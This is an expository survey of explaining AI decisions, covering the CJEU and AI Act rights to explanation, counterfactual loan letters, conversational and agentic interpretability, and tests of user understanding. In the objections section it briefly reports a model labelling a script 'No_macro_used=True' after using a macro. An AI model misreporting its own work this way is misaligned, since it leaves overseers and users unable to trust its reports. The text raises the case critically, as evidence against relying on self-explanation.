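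The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes information meaningful, holding that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. A system's complexity does not excuse its operator from giving this explanation, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, and they can't do that without understanding the reasons for it.

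So the lender could not simply send the applicant its formula, or a printout like the Digitalis Advisor's. Her letter comes closer, but it doesn't mention her job, and the judgment requires that she be able to tell which of her personal data the lender used. An explainer that selects only what made the difference would leave the job out, so the law here requires more than a well-selected explanation would include.

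The judgment also suggests a form for the explanation. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Imaginative Thought* illustrates the idea with a bank customer who would have received a loan by asking for $2,000 less, and notes that researchers have designed several hundred algorithms for generating such statements. The loan amount is something the applicant chose, however, while the Court referred to personal data. A careful lender would therefore cover her payment record as well:

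> We refused your application because this loan would have brought your debt payments to €1,000 a month, out of an income of €2,500. That is too much for someone with two late payments in the past two years. We would have approved the full €20,000 if you had no late payments, or a smaller loan of €12,500 even with the two. We also considered how long you have been in your job, but more time there would not have changed the decision by itself.

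The words "by itself" are necessary. If she had made only one late payment, four years in the job would have been enough.

The Court relied on the same guidance that Esposito cites against full disclosure, but a company's explanation still has to describe what its system actually did, so reasons that merely sound good can't meet the standard. If the company discloses a different result from the one it used, it has to explain the difference.

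An applicant still has no easy way to verify what a lender tells her. If a company considers the details a trade secret, or if disclosing them would reveal other people's data, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would put a trade secret at risk. The authority may therefore need something like the auditor's version to check that the version given to the applicant is true.

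These GDPR rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can't necessarily avoid them by having an officer sign the refusal. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

### The AI Act and the NIST principles

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides a second European right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, here the lender, must provide this explanation. The company that built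 the model must give the lender the instructions it needs, but does not have to answer the applicant. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

It is less clear whether the applicant can already use this right in December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted that summer, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the law it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore face an argument about whether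 it covers her yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies against assuming that the Omnibus extended every deadline, and a lender that starts giving explanations now avoids the question.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary principles for explaining AI systems. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, calls an explanation *meaningful* if its intended audience can understand it. One system may therefore need different explanations for different audiences. A separate principle, accuracy, requires an explanation to reflect the system's process correctly.

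### What different readers want

Neither the Court nor NIST says which form of explanation a particular audience prefers. Medicine has the most evidence on this, because doctors and patients often need an explanation of the same result. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what led to a result and how. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning.

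One possible reason is that patients, like loan applicants, want to know what they could change. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) offers some support from a very different setting, automated buildings. Participants compared explanations of events such as a locked meeting room door. They tended to prefer a plain cause when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted control or a deeper understanding. They preferred counterfactuals more strongly when the explanation pointed to something they could do.

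Professionals also want information they can act on, which the people who build their tools tend not to offer. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output in their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Similarly, it would probably help a loan officer more to know that one corrected late payment won't reverse the decision than to know how accurate the model is across all applicants.

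Physicians seem to prefer explanations that combine words and pictures. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn around the relevant part of the image. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so high ratings for an explanation don't mean it helps people spot mistakes.

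In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to different kinds of AI help or none. According to *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release on the study, the 101 participants worked without AI or received a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. Those given the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI.

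Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. According to Othman's report in the newspaper *Al-Ittihad*, the physicians were most accurate when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation. Laypeople became more accurate with AI, but mainly because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

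The two experiments differ in many ways, so the contrast has no single explanation. It may matter that the radiologists were reading images in their own specialty and could look for the features described in the step-by-step text themselves. If so, a builder should include details that the particular reader can check. The applicant can use her own records to check whether she paid late twice, but not whether each late payment lost her 8 points.

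### Whether language models hit the level they aim for

A language model could write all three versions of the loan explanation in seconds. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of role for generative AI, as a partner that helps people understand instead of a tool for exposing algorithms. This works only if models can write for a given reader, and prompting a model for a simple explanation doesn't guarantee that it will write one.

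In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" They asked models to answer each question for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. They also told the models to leave out greetings and ornamental words, because GPT-4 tended to make elementary explanations sound suitable by mentioning things like playing in the park.

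For 400 of the questions, three people read each of GPT-4's explanations without knowing its intended level and judged which level it suited. The majority judgment matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three levels. Readers placed most of the explanations at high school level, and even placed a few of the elementary ones at graduate level.

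For comparison, the researchers searched the web by hand for explanations at each level for 40 questions, using research papers for the graduate level and a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" for the elementary level. These explanations matched their intended level 79% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the hand-picked texts because two researchers discussed which ones to keep, but it shows that readers can recognise the levels when the texts really differ.

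Automatic measures suggest the problem was that GPT-4 varied the length and vocabulary of its answers without changing their readability much. Its answers averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary school, 7.1 for high school and 8.5 for graduate school, and those for higher levels contained more complex words. Yet scores on standard readability formulas overlapped heavily across levels. Three smaller models showed a similar pattern. In a second study, people judged explanations for their own level by whether they learned something new and could connect it to what they already knew. They found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their needs than the hand-picked ones.

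The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the 50% figure probably no longer holds. The method is still useful for checking a newer model. A lender could show people the model's letters without saying who they were written for, and ask them to identify the intended reader of each one.

### Tailored text or one good text

Even if a model always matches the user's level, its tailored explanations may be no better than one clear text for everyone. Many experiments don't compare the two directly. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people compared doctors' notes with AI explanations written for particular audiences, such as a teenager with migraine. They preferred the AI explanation in 70% of responses and the original in 21%. But doctors' notes are hard for most people to read,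 and a plain rewrite for the general public might have done just as well.

Research on tutoring systems comes closer to making the right comparison. Conati and colleagues (2021) studied a program that gives students hints and explains why. Some students who might benefit from the explanations tended not to engage with them, particularly those who scored low on conscientiousness or on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing Explanations of AI-Driven Hints to Users' Cognitive Abilities*, designed a version to encourage these students to engage with the explanations. Students given this version used the explanations more, understood the hints better and learned more than similar students given the standard version.

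This is good evidence that personalising can work, but the personalisation targeted students' willingness to read an explanation, not the difficulty of its wording. The studies of expertise reversal give some reason to adjust the amount of detail to what a person knows. There is less reason to rewrite every sentence for every reader. Each new version could introduce a false claim, and language models have changed the level of their explanations in response to labels such as income or disability. A lender with limited time would do better to write one careful letter for applicants and check every sentence against the model.

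### When the user has no word for it

So far, every quantity in the loan model has had an ordinary name. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that takes bank statements as input, and the network uses a pattern in the timing of payments that nobody has named. Someone explaining the network's decision might call this pattern "irregular spending". That simplification is false if many people with irregular spending don't show the pattern and some people with very regular spending do.

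One alternative is to teach the concept through examples. Schut and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its activations for directions that separate the line of play it chose from a worse one it considered. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrate it, chose better moves in other such positions. They judged whether a concept was new by comparing it with human games.

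Four top grandmasters then worked through puzzles in three stages. They first solved positions on their own, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. The researchers did not have to describe the concepts in words for this to work. But four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

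Another option is to invent a word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words for each other's. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word let users control the length of a response and another made the model's answers more varied.

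People could already describe what both of those words stand for, so the words are better evidence that a person can teach a model a new word than that a model can teach a person a new concept. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), partly explored the second possibility by asking models what their new words meant. The researchers tested each answer by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some of the substitutes that worked had no apparent connection to the behaviour, so they explain nothing to a user, though they may be faithful synonyms for the model.

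Neither method would help the loan applicant much. Grandmasters will happily study difficult positions, but she won't compare dozens of strangers' bank statements, and a made-up word in a refusal letter would only annoy her. A counterfactual can explain the decision without the missing word. The lender might change the dates, run the network again, and find that it would have approved the loan if her rent had left her account after her salary arrived each month. That is true and understandable, though it describes only one instance of the pattern. If the lender can't find even one such statement, it has a strong reason to go back to a model that people can read.

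### A short account first, with detail on request

Whatever the wording, a single letter can't suit both the applicant who wants a quick answer and the one who plans to appeal. *Progressive disclosure*, a long-established technique in interface design, gives everyone a short account first and lets each person open more detail. The lender could arrange its explanation in three layers:

1. the letter, including the list of data it used;
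2. the records behind the letter, such as the date of each late payment, with a way to dispute them;
3. the points for each factor, the pass mark and the rule that late payments cost more above a debt ratio of 35%.

Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied a system that estimated people's emotions from their writing. Users expected a version that showed more of its workings to perform better, but many changed their minds after using it, because the extra information distracted them and undermined their simple understanding of how the system worked. The researchers suggested starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors and giving more detail later.

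The applicant needs to know from the start that a wrong record could have led to the loan being refused, though hiding errors may be harmless in a system that guesses moods. Many people will never open the second layer. If the first layer gives only the reason that her debts are too high for her income, and the late payments appear only when she clicks "more", everyone who stops at the first layer gets a false explanation.

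## Explaining in conversation

The loan applicant reads her letter and writes back, "Could I take the €12,500 now and borrow the other €7,500 in a few months?" Everything in the letter was true, but her question shows that she thinks the lender judges each loan separately, when it actually counts all her debt payments together. A second loan would bring those payments back to €1,000 a month, so the lender would refuse her again for the same reason.

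The lender could add a sentence to every letter correcting this belief, but other applicants will have other wrong ideas, and a letter that corrected them all would be too long for anyone to read. A reply to an applicant's question can be shorter, because the lender can tell from the question which belief to correct.

People don't always realise that they have something to ask. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score in turn, including a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single factor, such as the rate of on-time payments, went up or down. Participants read the curves correctly. But when the researchers asked which factors had affected the current score the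 most, all nine worked out an answer from the size or shape of the curves, which don't contain that information. A steep curve shows that changing a factor would change the score a lot, but it doesn't show how much the factor's present value contributed to the score.

The researchers then showed all three explanations side by side. One of them, a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered the score, did answer the question, but seeing it didn't reliably help. One participant ranked the factors by their curves, thought the chart showed the same ranking, and took that as confirmation that the curves could be used to rank factors.

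### Building an explanation together

Some researchers conclude that both sides build an explanation together during a conversation, a process they call *co-construction*. The dialogue programs of the 1980s and 1990s already let users interrupt or reply "Huh?", but co-construction gives the user a larger part. Even what needs explaining can change as they talk. The loan applicant first asked why the lender had refused her, and now needs to know how it counts her debts.

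*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) describes two moves that the explainer repeats. *Monitoring* means finding out what the user currently understands, for example by asking a question. *Scaffolding*, a term from research on teaching, means adjusting the help to fit that understanding. A good teacher also withdraws the help as the learner improves.

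In an experiment by Clark and Krych on people working together, pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. A text chat removes many of the cues people rely on, such as a frown or a change of tone, so a system has to get its evidence from what the user types.

### A conversation about a changed file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop, where some totals are a cent too low. The agent changes rounding.py, and the totals are then correct. The developer asks why the agent didn't just edit the checkout page.

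The agent first states the point in one sentence: "The checkout page gets its totals from rounding.py, and the mistake was in there." This is supported by its log, in which the agent traced a wrong total to that file before editing anything. The agent then offers to show how it found the mistake or what else the change affects. The developer replies that the explanation makes sense and she doesn't need more.

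"Makes sense" is weak evidence that a user has understood an explanation, since people say it either way. So the agent asks her to apply the explanation: "Which of the shop's totals will look different tomorrow?" She answers that only the checkout page will change.

Her answer is wrong, but there could be several reasons. She may think the shop's invoices have their own rounding code, or she may know that they share the file but think the shop calculates them only once a month. To find the misunderstanding, the agent asks where she thinks the invoices get their totals. She says they have their own code.

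The agent can now repair the mistake by naming the wrong belief and giving the right one: "They did until March, when someone merged the two. Invoices use rounding.py as well now, so some of tomorrow's will be a cent higher." The developer replies that refund emails must be affected too and she should warn the accounts team. She has applied the explanation to a case the agent never mentioned, so the agent confirms that she is right and stops explaining.

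The check was worth her time because without it, the shop would have sent out changed invoices that no one expected. If the agent had only renamed a variable, its first reply would have been enough.

The system should also stop if the developer ignores its check question. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring chats from nine collections in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*. In the benchmark collections, some of which use simulated students, students usually went along with the tutor's guiding questions. Students using chatbots for their own studies did so less, and often steered the chat back to what they wanted. The researchers don't consider this necessarily bad, because the students' goals often differed from the chatbot's. The system should probably ask a developer at work no more than one check question, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

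Builders can't rely on a model's own habits in asking for clarification. Neagu and colleagues cite a finding that language models were 16 times less likely than people to seek it. But Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, cite other findings in which models asked more questions than people, and asked more as the conversation went on. People typically stop trying to clear up a misunderstanding after one or two turns.

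### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for talking about a machine learning model. TalkToModel is designed for models that classify rows of data, such as patient records. It handles the user's questions but none of the later steps.

In one TalkToModel example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) went up by 10. A language model translates the question into a short program that selects the patients over 30, runs the prediction, raises their BMI by 10 and runs the prediction again. TalkToModel runs this program on the diabetes model and puts the results into a fixed template. The share of these patients whom the model classifies as diabetic rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The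 user can then ask how important BMI is "for the over thirty group", and the system uses the earlier conversation to identify those patients.

The language model only translates questions into programs, so it can't invent the figures. If it mistranslates, the user gets a true answer to a different question. The best version produced exactly the intended program for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the data. The template partly makes up for mistranslations by repeating the conditions, such as "age greater than 30", which gives the user a chance to notice an error.

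The researchers compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 machine learning professionals each answered five questions with one system and five similar ones with the other. They could also choose "could not determine".

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
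| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The difference is large, but the questions required looking up facts, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several clicks. The study is good evidence that people find facts about a model faster by asking for them. It didn't test whether they could then predict what the model would do, and TalkToModel can't detect when someone has misread an answer.

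### Naming the mistake

Xuan and colleagues gave their nine interviewees a similar chatbot, which chose a suitable explanation for each question. The participants got the right information but often kept their mistaken reading of the old explanation. One participant read about the chart that ranks the factors but insisted on using the curves instead.

Research on learning has likewise found that correct information often fails to displace other misconceptions unless someone points out the conflict. The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which compares the user's question with a list of what the explanation on the screen can and cannot support. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why not and then shows an explanation that can.

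They tested it on 316 people. Each person saw either the chart or the curves and had the full chatbot, a version that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't answer, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

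| Correct answers | No chatbot | Points out the limit | Also shows the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Chart, "cannot tell" questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer. With the chart, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. It should have fallen if the chatbot had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often.

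A more serious gap is that no group had a chatbot that showed the right explanation without naming the mistake, so the only evidence that this is not enough comes from the nine interviews. People with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the benefit may come from the extra practice. Even so, the study is the most direct support for the repair step. It suggests that a system should tell users what was wrong and also give them what they were looking for.

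### Whether language models notice misunderstandings

The Explanation Navigator uses a prepared list of common misreadings, but a general-purpose model has to detect a misunderstanding without one, often from a question that doesn't mention the misunderstanding.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 questions that rest on a misconception. In one, someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes asks how to make it thicker, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Models scored 0.75 to 0.92 out of 1 for answering the question as asked, but only 0.33 to 0.71 for solving the underlying problem. On the questions from technical forums, models identified the misconception at most 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for the human answers.

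The comparison somewhat favors the human answers, because the researchers found those forum questions by searching for discussions in which someone had already pointed out this kind of problem. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' failure. When they could choose between two ready-made answers, they picked the one that addressed the real problem up to 84% of the time. A builder might therefore get better results by having a model draft several replies and choose among them, though the study didn't test this.

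There is also evidence that models can infer what someone doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which a learner moves down a network of points, collecting the reward at each. The learner knows only some of the links and takes the best route they know of. A teacher watches one attempt and may reveal one link. A lazy teacher would reveal a link between two high rewards, while a good one would use the route to work out which links the learner doesn't know. Most models' choices were closest to the good teacher's.

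The researchers also had models list three links the learner probably didn't know, then choose one to reveal. The models made sensible lists, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. So telling a model to write down what the user doesn't know may not be enough to make it explain better. But the puzzle is much simpler than a real conversation, because the learner always takes the best route they know and the teacher acts only once.

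Fichtel and colleagues had people talk with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, for up to 15 minutes to learn about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. For some participants, the researchers instructed the model only to explain the topic. For the others, the researchers also described monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both. After exclusions, the study had 277 participants.

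With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions about what people knew, and participants rated it higher for this style of teaching (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7). But they didn't understand more, answering 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other group.

One reason may be that the model monitored participants' understanding but didn't adjust its explanations properly. In the 14 conversations where a participant signalled that they hadn't understood, the next explanations were about 15% less complex for sleep and 14% less complex for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. These averages come from very few conversations and vary widely. Participants who did more of the explaining also understood slightly more. This fits earlier research on learning, though people who already understand a topic may just be more willing to explain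 it.

Repair must also work when the system is the one that is wrong. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models maths problems, about half of them unsolvable, and then questioned their answers. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave up over 40% of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady on solvable problems. But after wrongly answering an unsolvable one, it corrected itself only 13% of the time if the user suggested another wrong number, compared with at least 34% after a neutral question.

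Newer models probably do better, but builders should test for both faults. If the developer insists that invoices have their own code, the agent should check the code again and show her the line that proves or disproves it, rather than repeat itself or give in.

### Agentic interpretability

In these experiments, the explainer was discussing a topic or some other model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should also teach people about themselves. *Agentic interpretability*, as they define it, has three components:

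- *Proactive assistance.* The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, instead of only answering questions.
- *Multi-turn interaction.* Understanding develops over a long conversation, with room to try again.
- *A mutual mental model.* The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, either in an explicit record or just by using the conversation so far. The user meanwhile builds a better mental model of the system.

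Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind hope this will help people keep up with models that have learned things humans don't know. They imagine AlphaZero discussing its chess concepts with a grandmaster and designing puzzles around whatever the player finds hard.

They argue that the model can't do this without an estimate of the user, because it would have to guess what the user needs or include everything they might need. This is a good argument against explaining in a single message. It is a weaker argument for a detailed user model, because people using TalkToModel got what they needed by asking for it. The estimate matters most when users don't realise that they have misunderstood. Even then, the Explanation Navigator mainly needed information about what the person had asked and which explanation they were looking at.

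Kim and colleagues contrast their idea with *inspective* methods, such as probes, which researchers use to examine a model's internals without its cooperation. The two can be combined in what Kim and colleagues call "open-model surgery", where researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of a model while asking it to explain what changes, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery.

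### Objections to agentic interpretability

One objection is that the model may deceive people. Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced models don't consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should learn from them while that is true. They accept that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, but add that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent through a long conversation, especially while researchers are altering its internals.

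Kim and colleagues are right to concede this, but the rest of their reply is weaker. Occasional deception is enough to mislead a user who can't tell when it is happening, and Claude Mythos Preview once labelled a script "No_macro_used=True" after using a macro. The claim about long conversations is an untested conjecture. Contradictions also wouldn't show whether a model is lying or doesn't know, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They sensibly suggest that the person and the model could find out together by trying out cases, but the evidence would then come from the cases rather than from the model's account of itself.

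*Conversation gives incomplete coverage.* Kim and colleagues agree that it is an inefficient way to find every mechanism in a model, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour can't rely on it alone. This matters much less to the developer, who needed to know about one changed file. Proactive assistance, in which the model raises things the user didn't think to ask about, could fill some gaps if the model can identify which things matter.

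Explaining a model through conversation leaves no shared record, because each conversation is different. A chart or a list of rules is the same for everyone, so people can criticise it and reach agreement. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary report at the end, which people can check and improve. This mostly solves the problem. The report should list each claim about the model with the evidence for it, and the builder should also keep the full transcript, because a summary by the same model could repeat its mistakes or omit the point where it changed its explanation.

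*Experiments are hard to repeat.* The user's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are alike. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that this makes it hard to isolate what caused a result. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users for quick, cheap results during development, but ultimately measuring real people's success at a task.

Simulated users help find obvious faults in an explanation, but they are poor evidence that it works. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models with real learners talking through problems, and found the models too coherent, wordy and confident. A simulated user may never have the muddled idea that the explanation needs to correct. It may also answer every question that checks understanding, which real students often don't.

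Researchers can repeat an experiment even though they can't repeat a conversation exactly. They can assign enough people at random and give them all the same test afterwards, as Xuan and colleagues did. They can also compare how the conversations went. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this with a puzzle that has a known solution, by labelling each message that asks for clarification, repairs a misunderstanding or accepts what the partner said. The researchers can then see whether pairs need fewer repairs over time, as well as whether they solve the puzzle.

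## Testing whether the user has understood

Anyone who tests an explanation on people has to decide what to measure. Suppose a company's program sorts customers' emails into "urgent" and "can wait", and usually marks an email urgent if it mentions a date in the next three days. An employee reads a page listing the words and phrases the program relies on most, with dates at the top. She may like the page, or feel that she understands the program, and still be unable to predict how it will sort the next email. Even if she can predict every label, she may not do her job any better, for instance by catching urgent emails that the program has marked "can wait".

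Many studies ask people only for their own impressions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained an AI system's decisions, with and without a text written by a language model. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust 0.26 points higher. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure participants' mental models objectively. This limitation matters because people can feel sure of a wrong reading, as did the interviewees in Xuan and colleagues' study who ranked factors by the shape of a curve.

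*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding as the abilities to recognise what a piece of information means and to assess, predict, intervene in, explain and design a system. Researchers can test each of these abilities, and the right ones to test depend on the person. The employee needs to predict what the email program will do and catch its errors, while a developer may also need to change it.

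### Why people overrate their understanding

One reason to distrust self-ratings is that people tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with a procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

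People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. An employee who uses the email program every day could easily make the same mistake.

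Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading AI explanations. They showed 107 online participants a table of 16 loan applications, with a model's estimate of each applicant's risk of default. The table had no explanations at first, but the researchers then added *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Shading in each cell showed how far that input had raised or lowered the estimated risk. Participants explored the table, described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked, took an eight-question prediction test, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding after every stage.

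| Stage | Average self-rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Table without explanations | 4.33 |
| Table with explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 4.61 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 |

On average, they got 2.66 of the eight questions right. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing would get about 1.9 right. A rating of 4 was supposed to mean that they understood which inputs mattered more than others, and people who understood that should have done better.

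This is only a partial replication, because the online group's ratings barely moved when they had to explain the model. The ratings fell once people saw how badly they had done, which would lower almost anyone's confidence. Another 40 people, who took part with a researcher present, spent much longer on the tasks than the online group, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote their explanations. Users working alone may therefore remain overconfident until someone shows them their mistakes.

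A user's rating of their own understanding may still be inaccurate after it falls. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. To find out what a user knows about a system, a builder has to ask questions with checkable answers.

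### Four tests

Each of these tests can be run on the email program.

1. **Predicting outputs on new inputs.** Pick emails that the user hasn't seen and that the explanation doesn't use as examples. Hide the program's labels and ask which label it will give each email, making clear that this may not be the right one. Count the correct predictions. The score measures *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a system's output on new inputs.
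2. **Predicting the effect of a changed input.** Show an email with its label, change one thing, such as deleting "by Thursday", and ask what the program will do now. Run the program on the changed email to get the answer. Include changes that make no difference, or users can score well by always predicting a new label.
3. **Spotting an error.** Show a mixture of right and wrong labels and ask the user which ones to correct. Count the errors they catch and the correct labels they reject separately, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error.
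4. **Explaining back.** Ask the user to write down how the program decides, without looking at the explanation. Score the answer against a list of points drawn up beforehand. The scorer shouldn't know which explanation the user read.

Asking users to explain back what they've understood is easy to fit into a conversation, but their answers are hard to score. An employee may write that the program looks for dates without realising that "our sale ends on Friday" contains one. A prediction test would reveal this. But a written explanation might show what the user was thinking, which a wrong prediction doesn't.

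Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used altered questions to test GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. Twenty-eight people saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. They then made the prediction while able to see GPT-4's explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

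The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Others contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

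An explanation can also improve one ability and weaken another. In the preliminary results of *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactual explanations helped people work out what to change to get a different result, but made them worse at generalising to other cases. Shapley explanations made people overestimate their ability to do both. A single test can therefore be misleading, and builders should choose tests that match what users will have to do.

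### How much the explanation contributed

Suppose the company tests its page about the email program on a group of employees. Before reading it, they correctly predict an average of 12 labels out of 20. Afterwards, they correctly predict an average of 16 out of 20 on new emails of similar difficulty. The page seems to have helped them predict four more labels.

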